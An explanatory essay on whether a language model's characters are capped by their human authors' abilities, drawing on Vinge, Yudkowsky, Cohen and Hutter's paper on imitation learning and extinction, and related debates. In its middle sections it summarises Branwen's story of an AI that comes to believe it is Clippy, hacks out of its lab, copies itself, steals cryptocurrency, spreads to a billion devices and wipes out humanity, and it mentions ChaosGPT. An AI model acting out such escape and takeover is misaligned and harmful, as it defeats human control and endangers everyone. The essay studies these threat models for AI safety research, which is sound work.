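# Who sets the limits of a character played by a language model, the human author or the model

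## Who limits what a fictional character can know and work out

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue a text from a very large body of human writing. If someone gives it the opening pages of a story, it writes more of the story, including what the characters say, notice and decide to do. People use these models to write fiction, to run characters in games and to stand in for human subjects in experiments. Every character a model plays has limits on what it can do, and it isn't obvious whether those limits come from the people whose writing the model learned from or from the model itself.

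Whether the human author or the model limits what a character can work out matters to a wider dispute about how capable language models can become. An *imitation learner* is a system trained only to predict or reproduce what its human examples did. The *human-level ceiling claim* is that such a system will not exceed the abilities of the humans it imitates. It would be evidence for this claim if a character played by a model were never cleverer than its human authors, and evidence against it if the character could work out whatever the model can. Novelists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed.

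### The novelist's problem

Suppose a novelist is writing a detective story in which the host of a dinner party has died of poison. The narrator can easily say that the detective is the finest mind in Europe, but when the detective speaks, the novelist has to think of what she says. If the case depends on an inference that the novelist can't find, the detective won't find it either. Similarly, the narrator can report that a scientist has proved a famous conjecture, but the proof can't appear on the page unless somebody has worked it out.

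Vernor Vinge, an American science fiction writer, found early in his career how hard it is to write a character more intelligent than any human. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with surgically raised intelligence and a wireless link to a government database. Vinge thought the important sequel would be about the first human to receive such an amplification, but he never wrote it. The reference page *Vinge's Law* reproduces a passage in which he recalls once trying something similar and sending it to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that, to avoid having to write out a superhuman thought, an author should keep the superhuman offstage or show him as a child, in disguise, or (a possibility Campbell hadn't mentioned) after he has gone senile.

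Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes both fiction and AI theory, restated the moral as a law that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the reasoning with chess. Anyone who could predict exactly which move the chess computer Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. A weak player can still be quite sure that Deep Blue will win without knowing how, and a novelist can likewise be sure that the detective solves the case.

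James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's verdict silly in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), because Campbell had printed stories about space travel decades before NASA. Harris thinks a writer can convey a superior mind through what it perceives and what it does with those perceptions. His examples are Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, where engineered people need less sleep and so have more time to learn, and *Flowers for Algernon*, where Charlie Gordon picks up languages and becomes hugely productive. He seems right that a writer can describe such a mind. But these characters gain hours, speed and output, which a narrator can report from outside, and neither example shows a writer putting an idea on the page that the writer was unable to have.

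Authors also have legitimate ways to write characters who are more capable than they are. They can spend longer on a problem than the character does. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so a fast mind is much easier to write than a deep one. Authors can also do research, such as looking up the toxicology a detective needs to know. And they can work backwards, choosing the poisoner first and then laying a trail of clues for the detective to follow.

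Yudkowsky's *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, a series of Tumblr posts that katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, recommended to other readers, lists these tricks more exactly. The author can plant an object in chapter two that solves the case in chapter nine, while the detective appears to improvise. The author can also limit the puzzles to ones the detective can solve, or make a clever-sounding idea work, though many such ideas fail in real life. Yudkowsky thinks such tricks make a character more intelligent than the author's effort alone would, but still require some effort.

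Research can expand what a character knows almost without limit, since the author can look up the facts. It is harder to expand what a character can work out, because extra months of work help only if the author eventually finds the inference.

### How a language model comes to play a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Repeating this produces sentences and eventually chapters. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers on an enormous amount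 of real writing so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next.

A model with only this training is a *base model*. If a base model is given the dinner-party story up to the moment when the detective begins to name the culprit, it spreads its probability over the six names and over continuations that name no one, such as the lights going out. It was trained only to match what human writers put next, not to be right.

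*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant by training it further with examples, ratings or rewards. In one common form, human raters or a second language model reward good answers and penalise bad ones, until the model produces good answers more often. This is a case of *reinforcement learning*, training by reward for results, which does not need a human example to copy. If a computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct, it can reward a solution that no person ever wrote down. A post-trained model may therefore not be a pure imitation learner, so a clever character played by one is weaker evidence against the ceiling claim than the same character played by a base model.

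In September 2022 a writer using the name Janus proposed that a base model is a simulator, an idea many people have since taken up. On this account the model is something like a set of physical laws for text, and characters are things that happen under those laws. One model can play George Washington, Darth Vader or a friendly helper, but it is none of these characters. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, a summary for non-specialists, extends the idea to ChatGPT, which it describes as a model that post-training has narrowed to a single helpful character. Researchers later developed this line of thought as the persona selection model.

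Shanahan and his co-authors compare a language model to an improviser, who settles a part while performing it, rather than to an actor who studies the part beforehand. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object has not picked one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user has it generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object. Similarly, if a model wrote the dinner-party story from the first line, several guests could still be the poisoner halfway through. The model could not work backwards from a known solution, as a novelist can, unless it first wrote out a plan. Shanahan and his co-authors describe an equivalent fix for twenty questions, in which the chatbot records its object in a hidden monologue.

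### Three levels of ability and two views

Once we separate the model from the character, the detective's cleverness could mean three things. The *stated level* is the ability she is described as having in the story or prompt, which here is the finest mind in Europe. The *author's level* is what the human author could know or work out with all the aids above. "Human author" includes both the person who wrote the character and the people who wrote the kind of text the model is imitating. The *model's level* is the best the language model can do on the same task, for instance when it is given the evidence as a plain logic puzzle and asked to name the poisoner.

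Each level includes both knowledge and reasoning, and a result about what a character knows doesn't show what the character can work out. A model may be able to list the symptoms of forty poisons, which few crime writers could do from memory, and still muddle six alibis that a patient crime writer would keep straight.

The dispute is about who the *effective author* is, meaning the one whose knowledge and reasoning actually limit what the character says and does. On the author's-level view, it is the human. The model learned to continue detective stories the way people do, and people get some of their puzzles wrong. A model that imitated them perfectly would make the same kinds of errors at the same rate. On this view, making the model bigger makes it imitate people more accurately, including their errors.

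On the model's-level view, the model is the effective author. No human wrote this particular detective's speech about this particular dinner, so the network has to do the deducing. The character can be as dim as the story requires, but her upper limit is whatever the network can do. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. This supports the part of the view that says no character can exceed the model's abilities, but it leaves open whether the model, playing a character, ever exceeds the abilities of the humans.

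An early anecdote fits both views, which shows how hard they can be to tell apart. Astral Codex Ten relays Janus's story of a user who asked a model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. People who think the model's level sets the limit can say the model had the ability all along and the first character wasn't using it, while those who think the author's level does can say the new wording made the model imitate better-informed people.

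### The averaging argument

The author's-level view has a precise form. Imagine an *ideal imitator*, whose probabilities match exactly how human authors would continue each text. The imitator can't see who wrote the text in front of it, so it has to allow for every possible author:

P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next | text, a)

Here *a* ranges over the possible authors. P(a | text) is the probability that author *a* wrote the text so far, and P(next | text, a) is the probability that this author would continue it in a given way. The formula is ordinary probability theory and doesn't require the network to contain anything like a list of authors.

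Suppose there are two types of crime writer. Careful writers have their detective name the right guest from the clues on the page 90% of the time, and careless writers 30%. If the text so far doesn't favor either type, each has a weight of 0.5, and the detective written by a model imitating these writers is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the text makes a careful writer much more likely, with a weight of 0.9, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. In general, a weight of *w* on the careful type gives a probability of 0.3 + 0.6*w*. The maximum is 0.9, when *w* is 1, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it.

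Under the formula, raising the weight on a careful writer from 0.5 to 0.9 means raising the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so the text must contain something that careful writers are nine times as likely to produce as careless ones. An exact and consistent timeline of the evening might be enough. Careless writers also call their detectives "brilliant", so stating the character's level that way probably won't raise the weight that far. If both types use the word equally often, the weight stays at 0.5 and the accuracy at 60%.

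So there is a cap, but it rests on several assumptions, and real systems may break any of them.

A model that imitates human writers is limited by the best writer on each case, but it can still beat every writer's average. Suppose one writer is right in 90% of poison cases and 30% of alibi cases, and another the reverse. Given an even mix of cases, each averages 60%. An imitator that puts a weight of 0.9 on the right specialist for each case scores 84% on both kinds, which is above either writer's average but below the specialist's 90%. A character's knowledge is therefore limited more by what the writers know collectively than by what any one of them knows.

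It also assumes that the program samples each answer according to the stated probabilities. The cap does not apply if the program always picks the most likely answer or takes a majority vote among many answers. Reinforcement learning also removes the cap, because the model is then no longer matching human continuations.

The remaining assumption is that the imitator is ideal. A real network has a finite size and finite training text, so it only approximates the human probabilities. Its errors could make the detective reason worse than the careless writers. They could also make her reason better than the careful ones, for example if the network has learned a general method for checking alibis but not the mistakes people make when they use it. Some prompts also have no human-written continuations to match. If a story calls for a detective who reasons better than anyone who has ever written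 one, no author in the sum can supply her next line, and it depends on how the network extends what it has learned.

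## A story about an AI that takes over the world

A superintelligent AI is an extreme case of a character who reasons better than its author. Nobody knows how to take over the world, so a novelist whose villain does it has to leave the method vague. It matters whether a language model playing the same villain would have to do the same, because people now connect these models to the internet and let them act. The AI researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter think it would, and their argument is the clearest statement of the author's-level view. They made it partly in reply to a short story.

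### Branwen's story

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a story Gwern Branwen published in March 2022, begins at a fictional company called MoogleBook. A researcher starts a routine training run and goes out to the bars. The run produces HQU, a system that learns by reward on a huge range of tasks, including games, programming and navigating websites. It also learns to predict text from the internet, so it is partly a language model and can play characters.

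During the night HQU acquires the concept of being an agent in a world. It then happens to train on an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that seems safe at first and later turns on people to make paperclips. Clippy's situation resembles HQU's, and the idea "I am Clippy" improves HQU's predictions, so HQU gives it a probability of about 0.001%. While playing the part at greater length, HQU imagines Clippy seizing the computers that set its reward, and it estimates a future reward far higher than any it has received. HQU starts to favor actions that Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and then counts those actions as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1% and keeps rising. Soon HQU breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out.

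From there Clippy exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency, spends the money on computing power, finds a bug in the Linux operating system, and spreads to about a billion devices. A more capable successor wipes out humanity.

HQU gets the idea of being Clippy from role-play, but it acts on the idea because of reward. A probability of 0.001% is one in 100,000, so a bet on being Clippy is worth making if the reward is more than 100,000 times the ordinary one. A pure imitation learner would not make this bet and would only give the Clippy story a weight of one in 100,000 when choosing its next word. If it drew every word from its own probabilities, that weight would rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average over many runs would stay at one in 100,000. The steady climb in the story therefore requires something, such as reward, that favors Clippy's actions.

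Readers noticed this when Branwen posted *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on the forum LessWrong. One suggested filling the internet with stories about friendly AIs, so that a system like HQU would identify with those instead. Another replied that HQU turns into Clippy because taking over would bring it more reward, and a story about a friendly AI wouldn't.

### Cohen and Hutter's reply

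*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that a very capable imitation learner would cause human extinction. One is Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of Branwen's story. They note that Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

The preprint, which Grilo (2024) shared on an online forum that April, opens with the argument that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from any human, so it would be a very bad imitator. Anyone who predicts this outcome therefore has to justify every step very carefully.

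Nobody has gained total control partly because nobody has been able to, which weakens the simple argument. Plenty of people have taken as much power as they could get. Cohen and Hutter could answer that the reason doesn't matter, since training pushes a model towards what people do, not what they would do with greater powers. But that answer assumes that the imitator has roughly human powers, so this half of the argument relies on the author's-level view, unlike the half about how few people would accept extinction.

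The journal *AI Magazine* published the paper on November 21, 2025, with a shorter abstract. It lists the same six arguments but omits the preprint's statement that advanced imitation learners "would likely not cause human extinction" and its mention of the simple argument. The title still makes the positive claim. The new abstract is more cautious, since refuting six routes to disaster doesn't rule out others.

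Cohen and Hutter call their version of Branwen's story the Character Destiny Argument. It has three steps:

1. An imitator trained on human text comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI.
2. When it predicts what comes next, it follows the story as it expects the story to continue.
3. It expects the AI in the story to take control of humanity and cause human extinction, so it does the same.

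This version no longer involves reward, only the part the imitator is playing. Cohen and Hutter wouldn't defend HQU itself. They think long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning pose a serious risk, because developers train them "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

They doubt that the first step would happen by default, but accept that someone could arrange it, as with ChaosGPT, a language-model agent whose maker told it to destroy humanity. They then ask what the imitator would write after that step. It would predict each word as the choice of a human writing a story about a superintelligence. That human doesn't know how to take over the world, and can at best describe a high-level strategy that works inside the story. The imitator would write the same kind of strategy.

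In Cohen and Hutter's thought experiment, a person opens a Google doc and writes a story in which a superintelligence takes over the world. The character would not take over the real world, even if its actions were connected to the internet as the person typed. They think the same is true if an imitator writes the story in the person's place.

This example may be convincing partly because it narrates actions instead of carrying them out. A sentence like "Clippy breached the satellite network" isn't a command that any computer can run, so connecting it to the internet does nothing. But a story can also take the form of a log of typed commands, and a writer who worked in computer security might include some that work. On the author's-level view, the character could then do about as much damage as the writer could. The reply still holds, because it rests on what the human author knows, but it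 doesn't make the character harmless.

Branwen's own story is a useful example of what a well-informed human writes. It cites a lot of machine learning research, but LessWrong readers still found gaps in the plan. One complained that it "handwaves" the step from controlling the internet to manufacturing things in the physical world, which takes factories and labour. Another thought that power plants would soon shut down once people started dying. Branwen replied that these readers had overlooked the nuclear war and the synthesised plagues. A reader who works on cryptography objected that the theft depends on a type of proof that nobody computes with floating-point numbers in practice. Branwen answered that cryptocurrency developers make equally bad mistakes all the time. Cohen and Hutter would expect a human's takeover plan to have gaps like these. The gaps are weak evidence for their view,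 though, because Branwen was writing fiction and didn't need the plan to work.

### Whether the text has to be a human's story

The reply assumes that the imitator treats the text it is given as something a human is writing. Cohen and Hutter defend this assumption by asking why a model would arrive at any other explanation of its training text when humans did write it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a way around this by separating imitation from prediction. The paper accepts that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to go beyond the people imitated. But it argues that a model that predicts people could produce something beyond the ability of any human it has seen, because it might predict that more capable humans will exist under some condition. For instance, given a prompt that looks like a physics paper from 2060, the model would predict what the physicists of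 2060 would write. Even then, in the paper's view, the output could not go beyond what some conceivable human could do.

How the model reads such a prompt depends on the weights in the averaging formula. Someone made up every page dated 2060 in the training text, so suppose the model gives a weight of one in a million to a real author from 2060. For the odds to become even, the page would need to contain something that a real future author is a million times more likely to write than a present-day fiction writer. The date and the word "superintelligent" aren't enough, since fiction writers use both. A correct result that nobody alive could find would be enough, but the fiction writer can't put one on the page. I expect Cohen and Hutter would give roughly this answer, and it seems a good one for an ideal imitator.

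The web now also contains a great deal of text written by language models, so the training data is no longer all human writing. If some of those models are better than people at certain tasks, the cap in the averaging formula rises to the level of the best model. Cohen and Hutter could fairly say that their claim doesn't cover a system trained on such text, because it is not simply imitating humans. But then their claim covers fewer of the systems that companies build.

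### Plans pieced together from many writers

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes building AI without goals of its own, argues that imitating humans need not keep an AI at human level. Developers train a language model on almost all written text, so it could plan with broader knowledge than any one person has.

Whether breadth produces a better plan depends on how the steps are combined. Suppose a plan has three steps in three different fields, and three specialists write such plans equally often. Each specialist gets the step in their own field right 90% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, each specialist gets the whole plan right with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9%. An ideal imitator also scores 0.9%, because the averaging formula holds for whole texts as well as for single words. If a user instead asks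 for each step in a separate prompt, worded so that the imitator continues as the right specialist, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. Splitting up the task therefore makes the same imitator 81 times as likely to get the whole plan right.

Cohen and Hutter would probably answer that people split up tasks too. Armies and research institutes combine specialists, and the training text includes what they write. Pooling knowledge raises the author's level from one writer to a good team, but no team has known how to take over the world either. This is a good answer about takeover but a weaker defence of a general human-level ceiling, because no human team covers every field that people have written about, and a set of prompts to one model could come close to doing so.

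*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also lists advantages that have little to do with the quality of any one piece of text. An AI system can use software tools, search through far more options than a person can, and run as millions of copies that exchange information quickly. The paper suggests that self-replication alone might be enough for an imitation-trained system to surpass human capabilities. Every message could then be one that a person might have written, while the copies together did things that no human organisation could. Cohen and Hutter's answer to the Character Destiny Argument doesn't address this. One response, based on their simple argument, is that a million good imitations of people still wouldn't want everyone dead. That response is about what the copies would want, and it doesn't limit their abilities.

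### Ideal and real imitators

The reply is most convincing for an imitator that matches its human very closely. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an idealised imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask the human for more data. Suppose one model of the human gives 70% to sending an email and 30% to waiting, and another gives 50% to each. If the imitator takes the lower figure for each action, it sends the email with probability 50%, waits with probability 30% and asks the human with probability 20%. Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how likely the imitator can make any event that would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout. The requests for help also quickly become rare.

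Leading language models don't work this way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, acknowledges that nobody yet has a practical way to approximate such an imitator. The published version, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), adds that current leading models are reinforcement learning agents kept close to an imitative base model.

For each word of its training text, a base model pays a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that the human wrote. Take the careful crime writers from the dinner-party example, whose detective names the right guest 90% of the time. If the model instead gives the right guest a probability *q*, its average penalty rises by

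0.9 × ln(0.9/*q*) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − *q*))

The training penalty is zero when *q* is 0.9, about 0.02 when *q* is 0.95, and about 0.37 when *q* is 0.999. It is therefore roughly eighteen times larger for a detective who is almost never wrong than for one who is slightly better than her authors. A network with limited capacity could easily leave the small excess uncorrected.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a related worry raised by the AI researcher David Krueger. He suggested that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler idea and pursue X optimally. They question whether an AI could be smart enough to take over the world but unable to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. Even a person who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper behaves very differently from an agent that first seizes the world's resources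 to make sure it succeeds. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to find any small change to the model that would explain the data better.

The penalty figures support them where the excess is large, and a takeover would be a very large excess. The figures give much less reason to think that a real imitator will stay exactly at its authors' level. An imperfect imitator is also more likely to get a plan wrong than to improve it, so imperfection alone doesn't make a takeover plan work.

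Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate people planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that it may, but they think it needs only the human kind of planning, which they describe as "not laboriously optimized, a bit lazy, pretty high quality". On their account, the human author's ability limits the planning inside the network as well as the text it produces. Yudkowsky has separately argued that predicting people's text can take more ability than writing it did, in which case human-level planning might not be enough.

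### Extinction and the human-level ceiling

Cohen and Hutter conclude that imitation learning would probably not cause human extinction. The claim that imitation has a human-level ceiling is much broader. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. It acknowledges that imitators can beat people by carrying out human actions faster and more reliably, but describes imitation alone as unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run.

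Cohen and Hutter seem to hold a similar view. In an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), they expected an imitation learner to act mostly as its human mentor would, and proposed a different kind of agent that they hoped would outperform the mentor. Still, the safety of imitation doesn't show that a model can't surpass the people it imitates. A model could untangle six alibis that no crime writer could and have no idea how to take over the world. It could also become able to take over and not do it, because it had learned human motives along with human reasoning.

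Cohen and Hutter's reply to the Character Destiny Argument assumes that a character can't outdo its author at one task, planning a takeover. They argue that because the human author can't produce a working takeover plan, the imitator can't either. This step would need more support if characters regularly worked out things that their authors could not. Cohen and Hutter could then argue that characters exceed their authors by far less than a takeover requires, or fall back on the claim that few humans would accept extinction.

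Takeover plans are a poor test of whether characters are more capable than their human authors. The author can't produce a working plan, and if the model also fails, it may have reached its own limit rather than the author's. To tell the two limits apart, researchers need a task on which they can measure the author's ability and on which the model does better than the author when it isn't playing a character.

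## Predicting a text compared with writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that people who expect a language model to stay at the level of its human authors misjudge what its training requires. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) A model learns by predicting human text, and predicting a text can be much harder than writing it was. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks the difficulty of this job is plainly not limited by the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, and he gives several examples. They work in different ways, and only some of them would let a character work out more than its author could.

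### Answers that come before the working

A simple example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second. The person writing the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model predicting the page is given 8,633 first and has to find 89. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, up to 89, which is the twenty-fourth. A model that can't do this, and gives each of those 24 primes an equal chance, has a training loss of −ln(1/24), or about 3.2, when predicting the first prime. A model that can factor the number has a loss of almost zero. Training therefore rewards factoring, although the person who wrote the list only had to multiply.

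Yudkowsky's next example uses a hash function, which scrambles a text into a string of fixed length. Computing a hash is quick, but recovering the text from a good hash is impractical. Suppose a page gives each hash followed by the text it came from. The writer only had to run a program, while the predictor would have to reverse the function. A forger who needed a convincing list could choose the texts, hash them and then put each hash before its text. This would not help the predictor, because training scores it on the particular text that follows each hash on that page.

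Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to factor large numbers. These two cases show only that human ability doesn't limit how hard the task can be. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is closer to something a model might learn. The scientists wrote down what happened in their experiment, but the model has to predict it from the introduction and methods alone.

*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* gives a medical example on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI. A model is predicting the next word of a doctor's report, which is about to give the patient's ammonia level on the third day. The model gives 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal", and the report says "normal". The penalty is −ln 0.2, about 1.6, whereas for "elevated" it would have been 0.36. Training then shifts the whole network slightly towards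 whatever made "normal" more likely. The doctor only had to read a lab result, but the model needs some medical knowledge to predict it well.

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* imagines doctors writing case histories of a new disease that nobody can explain. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A crude model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving its predictions, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

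### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same point using the example of a detective novel. He was speaking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, the day after GPT-4's release, in an interview transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). The novel has a complicated plot full of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argues that a model gets better at guessing such words by understanding the text better.

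A novelist who started with the poisoner and worked backwards to the clues never had to solve the dinner-party case. A predictor that hasn't seen the ending has to infer the culprit from the clues, as a reader does. If it gives all six guests equal probability, its log loss on the culprit's name is ln 6, about 1.8. If it gives the right guest a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1.

A model can also lower this penalty without working out the culprit from the clues. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) describes how authors add complications through carefully selected characters, who build tension and may mislead the reader. A model trained on thousands of whodunits could learn that the character with the most obvious motive is rarely guilty, and guess well from that pattern. It may also already know the ending. *WhoDunIt* (2025), a test in which models name the culprit, includes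 novels by Agatha Christie that people have discussed in public for a long time. A correct answer is good evidence of reasoning only if the story is new and the culprit can't be guessed from the conventions of the genre.

When the model writes the story itself, there are clues on the page by the time the detective stands up to speak, but nobody has decided whom they point to. To imitate a competent mystery writer, the model has to infer which culprit a writer who had planned those clues would have had in mind. A human who chose the culprit first and worked backwards to the clues can skip this inference. The model's story may look no cleverer than the human's, but writing it took an ability that the human may not have.

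### Fast work and other people's mistakes

Much of the text on the internet took somebody hours or days to write, while a model has a fixed amount of computation for each word. Yudkowsky guesses that GPT-4 does something like 200 sequential steps per word. A person can spend an hour writing a rap battle, but the model has to predict each word of it within those steps.

Commenters pointed out that people improvise rap battles too. The model's job is also easier than this description suggests, because it sees all the lines so far and supplies only one word at a time. The hard words to predict are those the writer chose with something later in mind, such as words that set up a rhyme at the end of the line, because the model has to guess the writer's plan. *If Anyone Builds It* cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude planned more than one word ahead. Still, the rap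 battle example is mostly about speed. Someone who does in a second what took the author an hour might go further than the author if given an hour, but the example doesn't establish that.

Yudkowsky's last kind of example is about mistakes. Suppose a bookkeeper never carries when she adds, so she writes that 47 + 38 is 75. Someone who knew her well could predict the 75 while knowing that the correct answer is 85. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who has this kind of insight into another person and reproduces that person's errors accurately when playing them. The actress need not be as error-prone as the person she plays.

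He extends the idea to a person who makes up nonsense words. A mind that could give a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo" would be far more capable than the speaker. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, replied that this example took readers into "the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods". He divided mistakes into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to go through the process that caused it, so a model can write the bookkeeper's 75 by adding without carrying, even if it doesn't know that the correct answer is 85. Random mistakes are hard to predict, like lottery numbers, so a sensible predictor with limited resources wouldn't devote much effort to them.

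Kulveit seems right about a bookkeeper who always makes the same mistake. But the training text also includes sums by many people who add correctly. To predict all of them well, a model needs both her method and the correct one, and some way to determine which applies. The comparison to an actress may therefore fit the model as a whole, even where a single role requires only imitation.

### What a faithful performance shows

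The audience still hears 75, even if the actress knows better. This limits how far Yudkowsky's argument applies to characters. Training can reward ability above the author's level, but a faithful performance still shows the author's level, because the author's words are the correct prediction. If the model had the bookkeeper answer 85, training would penalise it. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* likewise argued that text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, since none of the sources the model predicts would have written it. Cohen and Hutter say much the same about an imitator that plays a superintelligence.

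The list of primes is different because its author wrote the right answer and had information that the reader lacked. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) observes more generally that people's words depend on facts, intentions and goals as well as on the words before them. The averaging formula allows for this because it averages over how each author would continue *given that they had written the text so far*, and an author who began such a line with 8,633 already knew its factors.

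A user might then type in a product whose factors nobody knows, formatted like a line from the list. An ideal imitator with enough computing power would treat it as the work of someone who chose the primes first, and would write down the factors, even though nobody who made such lists could have worked them out from the product alone. The cap in the formula still holds, but it applies to what the author knew at the time of writing, including anything learned by choosing the answer in advance or reading an instrument.

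The medical report works the same way. If a user describes a new patient up to the second day, the model's continuation is a forecast of what a doctor will record on the third. The doctors whose reports the model learned from may never have made such a forecast, and might be bad at it. A doctor character could therefore be better at prognosis than the author, even though the model only predicts what doctors write. The bookkeeper gains no such advantage, because her author, whether careless or joking, meant her to write 75.

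### A hard task and a limited learner

Kulveit mainly objected that the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to what a learner with limited resources gets from it. He agreed that the ability needed to predict internet text isn't capped at human level. But he thought Yudkowsky was confused to call it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. Brains also predict what their senses will report next. Doing that without limit would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood, and no person comes close. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison between brains and language models, describing a brain that adjusts its connections to predict the next piece of sense-data.

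Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, illustrated this with a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by playing at random, without learning to break the encryption.

Yudkowsky answered his critics by narrowing the claim. He said he had been replying to people who think a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text, and that this doesn't follow. On that reading he is right, and both Kulveit and Christiano accepted the conclusion. But the argument only removes a reason to believe in a human-level ceiling. It doesn't estimate how far any actual model will get, and *If Anyone Builds It* says outright that the argument doesn't show language models will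 learn to automate science.

They might not get far, partly because training treats every word alike. A commenter called Ward A observed that people care whether a model knows which country Nairobi is the capital of, whereas training gives equal importance to predicting the word "capital" after "the". If the detective novel has 80,000 words, solving the murder reduces the model's total penalty by about 1.7. An improvement of 0.001 on every word, perhaps from predicting the author's punctuation better, reduces it by 80, or 47 times as much. A small network will therefore learn the punctuation first. As the easy improvements run out, words like the culprit's name make up more of the remaining penalty, so the incentive to reason should matter more in better models.

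There is direct evidence that a model can predict text better than people and still write badly. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) compared people with small models such as GPT-2-large. One of its measures was how often the top guess matched the next word or part of a word. People did consistently worse than even these small models, which wrote far worse stories than an ordinary human author could. So human ability doesn't limit a model's predictions in practice either, at least when the score counts all words equally. But predicting better than people on average evidently didn't enable GPT-2 to write good detective characters.

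dxu and habryka, in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, discussed this gap on a forum. The first asked whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output could match human output. The second expected many vastly superhuman abilities by then, giving as examples the number of facts it had memorised and the speed at which it wrote code. These are plausible examples, though they say more about knowledge and speed than about finding an inference that people can't.

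Another difficulty arises when a model continues its own text instead of predicting a human's. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post relayed the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that small errors then accumulate. If each word has a 0.1% chance of introducing an irrecoverable error, a 1,000-word text has only a 37% chance of avoiding one. In a chess commentary, for instance, the model might write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then treat this as true. But the calculation assumes that errors can't be repaired, and a writer can notice a mistake and correct it. Later evidence also counts against the argument. AGI Friday estimated in 2026 that a week with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would get more done than a week with a junior software developer, which would be surprising if errors accumulated this way in long outputs.

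Christiano also raised a question that Yudkowsky's argument leaves open, which is whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting it. For example, one could ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, or have it predict what a person would say while reasoning through the story step by step. If the second works better, the model gets part of its ability from copying human steps of thought, and those steps lead to correct answers for the same reasons they do when people take them. In 2023 Christiano thought each approach was better at some things, but that imitating human steps was more useful for most economically important work.

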